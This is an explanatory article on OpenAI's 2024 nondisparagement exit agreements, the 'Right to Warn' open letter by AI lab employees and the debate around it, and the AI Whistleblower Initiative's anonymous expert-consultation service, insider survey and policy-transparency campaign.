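# The AI Whistleblower Initiative and the 2024 Right to Warn Letter

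## What did OpenAI's exit agreements say, and how did they become public?

In May 2024, the press revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between equity they had already earned and their freedom to criticise the company. Less than three weeks later, on 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter asking AI companies to protect staff who speak about the technology's risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based nonprofit founded that year, supports such insiders. It did not write the letter, but it has since worked with some of the people behind it.

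A confidentiality agreement, or nondisclosure agreement (NDA), is a contract in which a person promises not to reveal a company's non-public information. Many technology companies use them. A nondisparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI's version would have stopped former staff from criticising it even on the basis of publicly known facts, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, an article first published in Lawfare, a legal affairs outlet.

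Startups often pay staff largely in equity, or shares in the company, which "vests", or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule set in the contract. Employees tend to think of vested equity like salary already in the bank. At OpenAI it took the form of "vested units".

An employee worried about a danger can report it inside the company (internal reporting), to a regulator or other authority (external reporting), or to the press and the public (public reporting). A promise never to criticise an employer rules out public reporting, and it can also obstruct external reporting if the contract makes no exception for authorities.

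### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI gave departing employees a "General Release and Separation Agreement", in which they gave up legal claims against the company. The same paperwork contained nondisparagement and nondisclosure terms. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed breached it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

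Some of the agreements' wording appears in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. Employees who signed promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", to make no derogatory statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and to accept unlimited liability for any damages a breach might cause. A critical blog post could therefore, in principle, have cost its writer more than they owned. The post also describes a "non-interference" clause as a ban on any action that might hurt OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that this clause was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships, and the authors conceded that he might be right.

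In exchange for a departing employee's promise of silence, OpenAI offered equity the employee had already earned. Companies typically offer extra severance pay, because a contract normally needs "consideration", something of value that each side gives the other. According to documents that Vox published in a second report on 22 May 2024, staff had 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units, but in two cases the termination documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the signature was due within seven days. Another, who asked for two more weeks, was warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

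OpenAI could also pressure departing employees by barring them from selling their equity. It was a private company, then valued at about $80 billion, so staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for "tender offers", occasional events at which the company lets employees and former employees sell. When one departing employee rejected the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel his units and wrote instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. He would keep his units but have no way to turn them into money. Vox observed that OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say it had never taken back anyone's equity. When asked about the tactic, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but this did not address people who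 refuse to sign.

The ban on mentioning the agreement kept all this hidden for years. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the nondisparagement terms to at least 2017. The threat to equity came later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it began in 2019, and a former employee from 2017 commented on the post that OpenAI was purely a nonprofit at the time and had given him no equity to threaten. People who signed could not warn their former colleagues, and outsiders could easily assume from their silence that they had no serious complaints.

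### Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox report

In April 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo announced on LessWrong that he had resigned from OpenAI, where he had worked on governance and safety for two years, with a focus on forecasting. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. He did not mention the exit agreement in his posts that month, according to AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

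In *simeon_c's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts on LessWrong, the user simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work might give Kokotajlo some money or recognition, since he had probably lost a good deal by refusing to sign. Another user, who was thinking of raising funds for him, asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo replied on 11 May that the equity was hard to value but was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". News outlets later estimated it at $1.7 to $2 million. Kokotajlo also gave his reason for refusing: "I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future." He added that he was still not completely free to speak, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined, and these still limited what he could reveal about what he had learned there.

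The comment spread widely on X, and on 17 May Piper published her first report. simeon_c thought it plausible that the thread led to the report, but AIWI notes that Piper has not confirmed this. People were also interested that week because Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its "superalignment" team with him, had just resigned. Piper wrote that the agreements explained why hardly any former employees would discuss what was going on.

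Piper later said in an interview that OpenAI had contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. A spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company saw this as a policy change. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said OpenAI had never used the provision and was changing the paperwork.

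### Who had signed the clauses

Four days later Vox published documents that seemed to conflict with that denial. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Altman's signature was on the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023. Under those documents, former employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The documents also allowed the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and to decide who could take part in tender offers.

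A signature is weaker evidence that Altman knew about the clause than an email discussing it would have been. Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely, and nothing Vox published shows Altman talking about the provision. But OpenAI had written the power into the founding papers of its equity scheme, so it was not a stray line in a personnel form. Kwon's message to staff, which leaked to Vox, also shows that some people at the company knew before the press did. He wrote that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's statement contradicted the papers he had signed.

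### What OpenAI gave back

In a memo on 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). CNBC also reported on the memo. The company said it would remove the nondisparagement language from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing nondisparagement promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee.

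Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing to sign, and for some weeks he believed he had given it up. OpenAI says he never lost it. Early reports that he had "surrendered" the money reflected what he and everyone else had reason to expect at the time.

The threat had worked on others without OpenAI ever carrying it out. On 24 May Hilton wrote on X, in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". But one former employee, who later worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, commented on LessWrong that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions and that she had assumed the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought people held back more because of confidentiality obligations and the labs' informal power over researchers. If she is right, OpenAI removed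 the most offensive restriction on its former staff when it dropped the nondisparagement clauses, but kept a more important one in place.

The number of people bound by the agreements is unknown. The usual figure comes from *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl and online by 1 June 2024. It compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff and concluded that over 500 people "may have signed", of whom only five had publicly reported their release. The figure of 500 covers people who could have received the agreement, and several of those the post had singled out by name wrote in to say that they had never signed it. The figure of five covers only public statements, so OpenAI may have released many more people who kept quiet about it. AIWI still gave the figure of five in its case study, which covers events up to early 2026.

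One former employee noticed that OpenAI's release email lifted his nondisparagement promise but apparently not his promise to keep the agreement secret. He therefore felt unable to say publicly that he had been released, and spoke only after writing to the personnel department for permission. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement and others that it was releasing them from particular clauses. The former employee at METR pointed out that her contract could only be changed in writing signed by both parties, which made the legal force of an email doubtful.

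### The complaint to the SEC and the senators' letters

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They urged him to act on a formal complaint the agency had recently received, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Because the whistleblowers are anonymous, it is unclear whether they include anyone who signed the Right to Warn letter.

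OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, but the SEC's rules against silencing whistleblowers extend to private companies. Whistleblower Network News, in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024), lists the four violations that the lawyers alleged:

- The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
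- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves contained violations.
- Employees had to waive the payments that US law offers to successful whistleblowers.

The lawyers wanted fines even where a company had already fixed its contracts, and they wanted all current and former employees to be notified that the improper terms were void.

The SEC complaint was narrower than the grievance reported in the newspapers, because the SEC's rules protect people who report to the SEC but do little for someone who wants to tell a journalist that a product is unsafe. The case did not depend on whether OpenAI had ever cancelled anyone's equity units. Legal Dive explained that the SEC has treated the wording of an agreement as a violation even when the employer never acted on it. In 2023, the SEC fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for barring employees from disclosing confidential information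 without making an exception for SEC whistleblowers.

On 22 July, five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements. They also asked it to remove other provisions that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers. Kwon replied on 31 July. According to a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) summarising his reply, OpenAI claimed it had voided the provisions for all current and former employees, told them so in May, and followed up with revised documents in July. NDTV reported that the pledge had an exception for specific cases.

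In a letter of 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought the company's permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had given it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. A week later, Warren and Trahan requested the May and July messages to staff and asked which document governs if the employee handbook allows reports to government agencies but a signed contract restricts them.

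The SEC complaint has had no publicly known result. AIWI found no disclosure of whether the agency took any action on it.

Bullock and Arnold argued in June 2025 that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had let it propose such terms, and that any other AI company could propose similar ones. A court might well refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower. But a former employee has to decide whether to speak long before any court rules, and the prospect of being sued can keep them silent even if they would probably win. California's whistleblower statute, which Bullock and Arnold considered the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, covered only reports of violations of the law, and much of what worried OpenAI's former staff was legal. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Karl Koch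 of AIWI (2026) attribute OpenAI's climbdown in Kokotajlo's case to media coverage and say the law gave him little protection.

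## What did the Right to Warn letter ask for, and who signed it?

When the letter appeared on 4 June 2024, OpenAI had already promised to drop its nondisparagement clauses. The signatories wanted every leading AI company to rule out such clauses. They also wanted staff to be able to share some confidential information about risks, which OpenAI had not offered.

### The argument

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. Their case for protecting insiders has five premises:

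1. AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are.
2. The companies have only weak duties to share this knowledge with governments and none to share it with civil society. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so the public cannot rely on all of them to volunteer it.
3. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
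4. Broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and some employees fear retaliation.
5. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks are not yet subject to any regulation.

They concluded that AI companies should commit to four principles that would let staff speak.

The fifth premise distinguishes AI from industries such as finance. TIME's report on the letter explained that US law protects people who report various violations in finance, and that they can receive a share of the resulting fines. But an AI researcher who thinks a company tested a dangerous model too hastily may have no violation to report.

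The signatories asked companies for voluntary promises, although they did not trust those companies to share information voluntarily and did not expect promises to be enough. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that these were "principles, not laws" that show where laws and company policies should go. He added that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly keeping to them. Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow campaigners also wanted lawmakers to regulate the industry, according to Kevin Roose's New York Times story on the letter, reprinted in the NZ Herald.

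### The four principles

In his essay, Saunders explains what kind of information each principle covers. He defines confidential information as anything non-public about a company, including internal discussions. Trade secrets are a narrower category of technical knowledge that would help a competitor copy the company's systems.

The first principle covers criticism that reveals nothing confidential. A company would promise not to make or enforce any agreement that bans risk-related criticism, and not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" is broader than "cancelling" and would presumably cover barring a critic from selling shares, which Saunders complained OpenAI had still not ruled out. A company could still forbid former staff to criticise it over matters unrelated to risk.

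Under the second principle, a company would set up a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders wanted all of them to receive a concern at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest could assess it. He contrasted this with a hypothetical company whose whistleblower phone line leads to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and keep embarrassing reports quiet. The independent organisation would cover cases where no regulator exists or regulators lack the technical knowledge. It would keep the details secret, but ideally it would have enough standing to announce that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

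Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, said the personnel department gave him a warning for sending the board a memo about poor security under his own name. He said the company later cited the memo as the reason for firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked information. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recounted the story in *OpenAI #8* (2024) and cautioned that it was only Aschenbrenner's side, though OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

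Under the third principle, a company would "support a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise risk-related concerns with anyone, including the public, provided they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. On Saunders's reading, if managers said openly in meetings that they did not care whether their AI made fair decisions, an employee could make that public, because the information, though confidential, would reveal nothing about how the technology works. He also thought a company would break the principle if it invited candid posts about its safety work and then quietly reprimanded the people who wrote negative ones.

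The fourth principle is the most contentious. A company would promise not to retaliate against people who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". Saunders took this to cover all confidential information related to a concern, which by his definition includes trade secrets. What employees may do depends on whether the company has set up an adequate anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation:

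- While no such route exists, employees keep their freedom to take concerns to the public.
- Once it exists, employees accept that they should use it first. They can go public without retaliation if it fails.

In both cases they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Saunders gave the example of an employee, Eve, whose company has promised to answer anonymous reports within 30 days. She reports a concern, hears nothing for 30 days, and then talks to a journalist, revealing as little as she can. If she had ignored the process and posted a rant containing intellectual property, she would have had no protection.

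This arrangement gives companies a reason to build a good process, since they can ask staff to use it only once it exists. But the signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Eve's case is easy because nobody replied. It would be harder if the company had replied promptly and she thought the answer was wrong. The signatories also left unclear whether staff must first raise a concern that involves no trade secrets through the anonymous process, as the fourth principle implies, or can take it straight to the public, as the third seems to allow.

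### The signatories and their lawyer

Thirteen people signed the letter, seven by name and six anonymously. Eleven came from OpenAI: five named former employees, two anonymous former employees and four anonymous people who still worked there. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

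Kokotajlo told the Times that the current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while working at one of the companies. He wrote that he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, his previous employer, and that he wanted to make clear the letter "was not just about singling out OpenAI". Mowshowitz thought the OpenAI staff's anonymity was telling, but pointed out that the signatories were a small percentage of everyone who had worked there.

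Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler organised the letter, according to an Associated Press report cited by AIWI. Ziegler worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021 and helped develop techniques later used in ChatGPT. Little is publicly known about how they brought the group together, but their lawyer seems to have been one point of contact. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had also advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, offered Kokotajlo his services for free after Vox's report on the exit agreements. Kokotajlo recalled on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that he then recommended Lessig to others who felt the same way.

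Within about a week of the letter, Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he had 15 clients from OpenAI, more than the number of people from the company who had signed. He was considering "every legal option", including a lawsuit. He believed that California law treats vested equity as wages and that OpenAI therefore could not withhold it to make people promise silence. His clients still worried that speaking out could expose them to legal claims.

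After resigning in February 2024, Saunders signed the exit agreement that Kokotajlo refused, to keep the right to sell his equity. He then spoke to the press anyway. OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce the agreement, but he did not consider this a guarantee. "I might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars," he told TIME. He and Kokotajlo both told the magazine that confidentiality agreements made it risky to speak even without a nondisparagement clause.

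Most of what is known about the named signatories' later careers comes from AIWI's case study, which is current to early 2026. Kokotajlo confirmed his position more recently in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, saying he had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists Saunders as a former member of its technical staff, which fits AIWI's account that he now works at Anthropic.

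| Signatory | Affiliation in June 2024 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | Formerly OpenAI | Executive director, Alignment Research Center |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Formerly OpenAI | Executive director, AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit |
| Ramana Kumar | Formerly Google DeepMind | Employer unknown; leads Verifereum, an open-source software verification project |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind; formerly Anthropic | Leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models |
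| William Saunders | Formerly OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Carroll Wainwright | Formerly OpenAI | Technical staff at an undisclosed organisation |
| Daniel Ziegler | Formerly OpenAI | Anthropic, where he stress-tests alignment methods |

Three of the seven work at leading AI companies, so signing did not keep them from working in the industry. This is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would have treated its own staff, since none of the three works there.

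### The companies' replies

OpenAI's statement to the Times neither accepted nor rejected the four principles. Lindsey Held, a company spokeswoman, said OpenAI was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also mentioned an anonymous hotline for staff. The company said it held regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders, according to Fingaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. These channels were all internal, whereas the signatories had asked for a route that also led outside the company.

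Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments, especially under strong commercial pressure. Google declined to comment to the Times and did not respond to TIME.

### What did the signatories leave unsaid?

Some critics thought the signatories had offered little evidence of danger. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Casey Newton wrote that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. He found only one specific complaint in Kokotajlo's interview with the Times. Kokotajlo said Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. He also said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Microsoft denied at the time that the tests had used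 any OpenAI model.

Newton objected more broadly that people who sign such letters don't connect their fears to particular products and decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like. He acknowledged that the confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed to lack substance, and concluded that staff should be able to talk openly about the risks they see.

On *Hard Fork*, which Newton co-hosts, Kokotajlo said it was "tricky" to give details because of his confidentiality obligations. He also said people did not need OpenAI's secrets to understand the dangers of AGI, which raises the question of why insiders need a right to disclose anything.

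Hilton gave a better answer in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI gave its safety teams too little time to carry out the plan, outsiders would have no good way to find out, and an employee who noticed could tell only the company. Evidence that a company is breaking its own commitments is usually not public, even if the general case for worrying about AGI is.

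Saunders provided some of the missing detail on 17 September 2024, when he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, which included the letter as an appendix, he said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He accused the company of having "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing for dangerous capabilities, and said the leaders of the superalignment team had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He asked Congress for legal protection for whistleblowers, a clear point of contact for them, and mandatory third-party testing before and after a system's release. His claims about security were much more specific than anything in the letter, but they were one former employee's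 account.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, complained in *The Open Letter* that the signatories had written about legal agreements when they should have been warning people about bias, misinformation and loss of control. He thought they should speak out and accept the consequences, since they were clever people who could write books. But few people will warn the public if they must first be willing to lose a lot. Kokotajlo and Saunders did put their equity at risk, and Hilton pointed out that employees who disclosed confidential information could still be fired and sued for damages.

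Critics could also dismiss the signatories as members of one faction. Roose reported that some had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose critics accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios about AI. Hilton replied that the problem was not "specific to any one flavor of risk or harm", and he hoped for support from people worried about other harms.

### The case for confidentiality

Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, made the main argument against the fourth principle. He agreed whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but thought disclosing confidential information from leading AI companies could be "outright dangerous", and that the signatories wanted to give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He thought a narrower request to discuss risk without revealing confidential material would have been enough. He said company leaders had long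 let staff talk publicly about the dangers of AI on the understanding that staff kept the company's secrets. If safety researchers reserved the right to break that understanding, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the researchers would have less influence over what the company released.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who was not a named signatory, replied that colleagues had sought her views on ethical concerns before launches, even though she might delay or stop the product, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This only partly answers Achiam, since objecting to a launch inside the company is different from telling a journalist about it afterwards.

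Saunders described going public as a fallback that nobody should need if the other processes were fair and responsive. "Carte blanche" therefore exaggerates what the signatories wanted in the long run. Achiam's reading is more accurate for June 2024, because the signatories wrote as if no company yet had an adequate anonymous route. In that case, staff could have gone to the public immediately, relying on their own judgement of what was necessary to reveal.

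Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far, because no company could credibly promise not to retaliate and the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He considered it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who raise the alarm, but thought that asking them to protect those people's jobs as well was a bigger demand. He argued that in a true emergency, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences.

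But Mowshowitz acknowledged that OpenAI, at least, would probably not build a serious reporting process unless it faced consequences for failing to do so. The fourth principle was the signatories' attempt to create such consequences. He preferred a regulator that could receive confidential information when a company's own process failed, but the signatories had no such regulator in June 2024.

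## How is the AI Whistleblower Initiative connected to the letter?

AIWI is not known to have helped write or organise the letter. Its founder, Karl Koch, was already thinking about AI whistleblowing in 2023, and his research was under way before OpenAI's exit agreements became news. Several people behind the letter later helped AIWI or endorsed its work.

### Origins and people

Koch described AIWI's beginnings in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview from August 2025. He had been a volunteer researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then left AI safety to work as a management consultant and start a software business, but the release of ChatGPT brought him back. In mid-2023 he was worried about an arms race between AI companies. Companies that want to cooperate on safety need to know whether their rivals are keeping their promises, and employees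 who can speak up are one way to find out. The letter's signatories instead argued for protecting insiders because the public needs to hold companies to account.

Koch first thought he might be too early, because OpenAI had just set up its superalignment team and the outlook seemed good. The crisis on OpenAI's board later that year made the work seem more urgent. He began a research phase in early 2024 and spoke to well over 100 governance researchers and company insiders that year. AIWI dates its founding to early 2024, and it had launched its first service by December 2024 under its old name, OAISIS. However, The Information reported in early 2026 that the organisation was founded about a year after the date AIWI gives.

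Koch runs AIWI with his co-founder Maximilian Nebl, another former technology entrepreneur, who handles its technology and security. AIWI describes itself as an independent nonprofit project. Whistleblower Netzwerk e.V., a long-established German organisation that supports whistleblowers, hosts the project. That organisation's managing director, Kosmas Zittel, is also on AIWI's team. Several other team members are volunteers.

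Among the letter's signatories, William Saunders has the best-documented connection to AIWI. He endorsed its first service in OAISIS's press release of 12 December, *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). He said the service would let lab employees "safely and responsibly obtain independent guidance". A footnote in the press release cites the letter as evidence that prominent researchers and lab employees want insiders to be free to raise concerns. AIWI thanks Saunders by name on its home page but doesn't say what he did.

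Koch said AIWI developed the service "together with one of the OpenAI whistleblowers from last year" (2024). He did not name the person or say whether they had signed the letter.

Daniel Kokotajlo also supports AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, as do Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig. Russell endorsed the letter and Lessig was the signatories' lawyer, though Koch called both of them signatories. None of the three is on AIWI's published team list. In its 2026 case study of the letter, AIWI claims no role in the events.

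### How Third Opinion works

AIWI built its first service, Third Opinion, for people who have seen something at work and can't tell whether it is serious. Koch said the way forward is fairly easy when something is clearly illegal, but much of what worries people in AI is in a grey zone. A senior member of one company's safety staff told AIWI that the difficulty of judging a risk's severity was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated this barrier lower, though Koch warned that this might only reflect a small sample.

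According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the service works as follows:

1. The insider writes a question that leaves out confidential information and anything that could identify them or their employer.
2. They send it over Tor, a network that hides a user's location, to AIWI's own installation of GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms use to receive anonymous tips. AIWI stores no email addresses, so the insider has to log back in to look for replies.
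3. AIWI refines the question with them, typically in an anonymous call with the camera off, and they choose independent experts together. The insider can suggest names and can refuse to let anyone they don't know see the question.
4. The experts accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. AIWI passes their answers back and relays any follow-up questions.
5. The insider either stops there or asks AIWI to refer them to a support organisation, where they can share confidential information under legal privilege.
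6. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

One of AIWI's sample questions closely resembles the OpenAI case. It is about what form of nondisparagement agreement would be concerning, unusual in the market or potentially illegal, especially in an exit agreement that affects vested equity. If the service had existed in early 2024, a departing OpenAI employee could have asked this without naming the company or admitting that such an agreement existed.

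But the answer might have come too late. AIWI warns that gathering opinions can take several weeks, though it tries to go faster when necessary, and some OpenAI staff had only seven days to sign. The employee would also have had to word the question carefully. AIWI asks for questions specific enough to get a useful answer but vague enough that a knowledgeable colleague could not identify the source. OpenAI's terms were so unusual that an exact description might have identified the company.

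Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, thinks Third Opinion would have helped him in 2022, when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He found the model's safety measures very easy to break, and the staff he dealt with would not answer his questions. He consulted friends in AI safety, then took his concerns to an OpenAI board member. OpenAI dismissed him from the testing programme, saying he had talked to outsiders. Labenz believes a confidential service would have removed that reason, though he accepts that OpenAI might have dismissed him anyway for bypassing staff. He donates to AIWI and helps it raise money, so he is not a neutral judge.

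His story also points to a limit of the service. When ChatGPT came out a few weeks later, Labenz learned that OpenAI had better safety measures than it had shown the testers. Independent experts could have told him whether what he saw was worrying, but they would not have known about those measures either.

### Does it meet the letter's second principle?

Under the second principle, staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Third Opinion lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously, whether or not their employer agrees. But an insider who asks an expert a question has not reported a concern to anyone with the power to act on it. AIWI does not forward questions to boards or regulators, and it says that Third Opinion does not provide whistleblowing support itself but refers people to organisations that do.

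Saunders hoped the independent organisation would raise a public alarm about a company. AIWI can't easily use Third Opinion to do that either, because it asks users to leave out the details and promises never to act without their consent. If ten employees of the same company wrote in, AIWI might not know they shared an employer.

AIWI does not guarantee secrecy either. It tells users that "100% security is never possible" and that many of the weak points are on their side, so they should not write from a work computer. It has also acknowledged that a court could force it to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted, which is one reason it tells people to leave out confidential information.

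### The insider survey

AIWI also surveyed people who work at the leading AI companies. Koch gave these results in August 2025, while the survey was still open:

- About half had little confidence in their ability to judge risks.
- None was confident that a government would understand their concern or act on it.
- More than 90% could not name a single organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- 55% worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know it existed.
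- All of them wanted companies to publish their policies.

AIWI has not published the number of respondents. It first sent a separate survey link for each company through its own network and more direct contacts, then put out a public call. It collected no names or contact details. The percentages therefore can't be taken as estimates for the whole workforce, and the two unanimous results could easily come from a small group.

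People who know AIWI, or who choose to answer a survey about whistleblowing, are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so their unanimous support for publishing policies is weaker evidence of wider support. Their ignorance of support organisations is striking given that interest, and their colleagues may know even less.

AIWI has since developed a new survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI checks that anonymous respondents work at these companies by asking trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer and by removing self-contradictory responses. AIWI says it will publish a report.

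### Publish Your Policies

On 30 July 2025, at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill, AIWI launched a campaign asking AI companies to make their whistleblowing policies public. More than 30 organisations and experts, including Transparency International, supported it, according to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). At the time, OpenAI was the only leading AI company that had published its policy.

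On the campaign's main page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, AIWI borrows the letter's argument that employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". It also quotes the second principle's request for an anonymous process. It then sets out two levels of transparency:

- **Level 1** is the minimum AIWI asks for. A company publishes its policy, including who and what it covers, how to report, how investigations work and how the company protects people who report.
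- **Level 2** is what AIWI wants companies to aim for. A company also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how many people left after reporting.

Level 2 would give the public some of the evidence Saunders wanted about whether companies keep their promises. Level 1 is a much smaller request than the letter's. AIWI says it rates only a company's openness, so a company could score well with a weak policy, including one that gives staff no anonymous way to contact a regulator.

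Koch argued that publishing would be essentially no burden on companies, because he was asking only for documents and figures that a serious company would already have. AIWI adds that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets. But its examples of what belongs in Level 1 include a clear statement that the policy creates "individually enforceable rights". Granting such rights would be good for whistleblowers, but it would burden a company that had never done so, because the company would have to change its policy and employees could then take it to court for breaking it.

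Koch said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately.

### Should employees report internally first?

AIWI focuses on companies' internal reporting systems because it expects most people to try them first. Its main evidence is a 2021 report by the SEC, which found that about three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards had first tried to resolve the problem inside their organisations. These whistleblowers had successful cases under US securities law, so the figure may not apply to AI researchers whose concerns don't involve illegal conduct. It also leaves out people who didn't need to go to the SEC because their employers fixed the problem.

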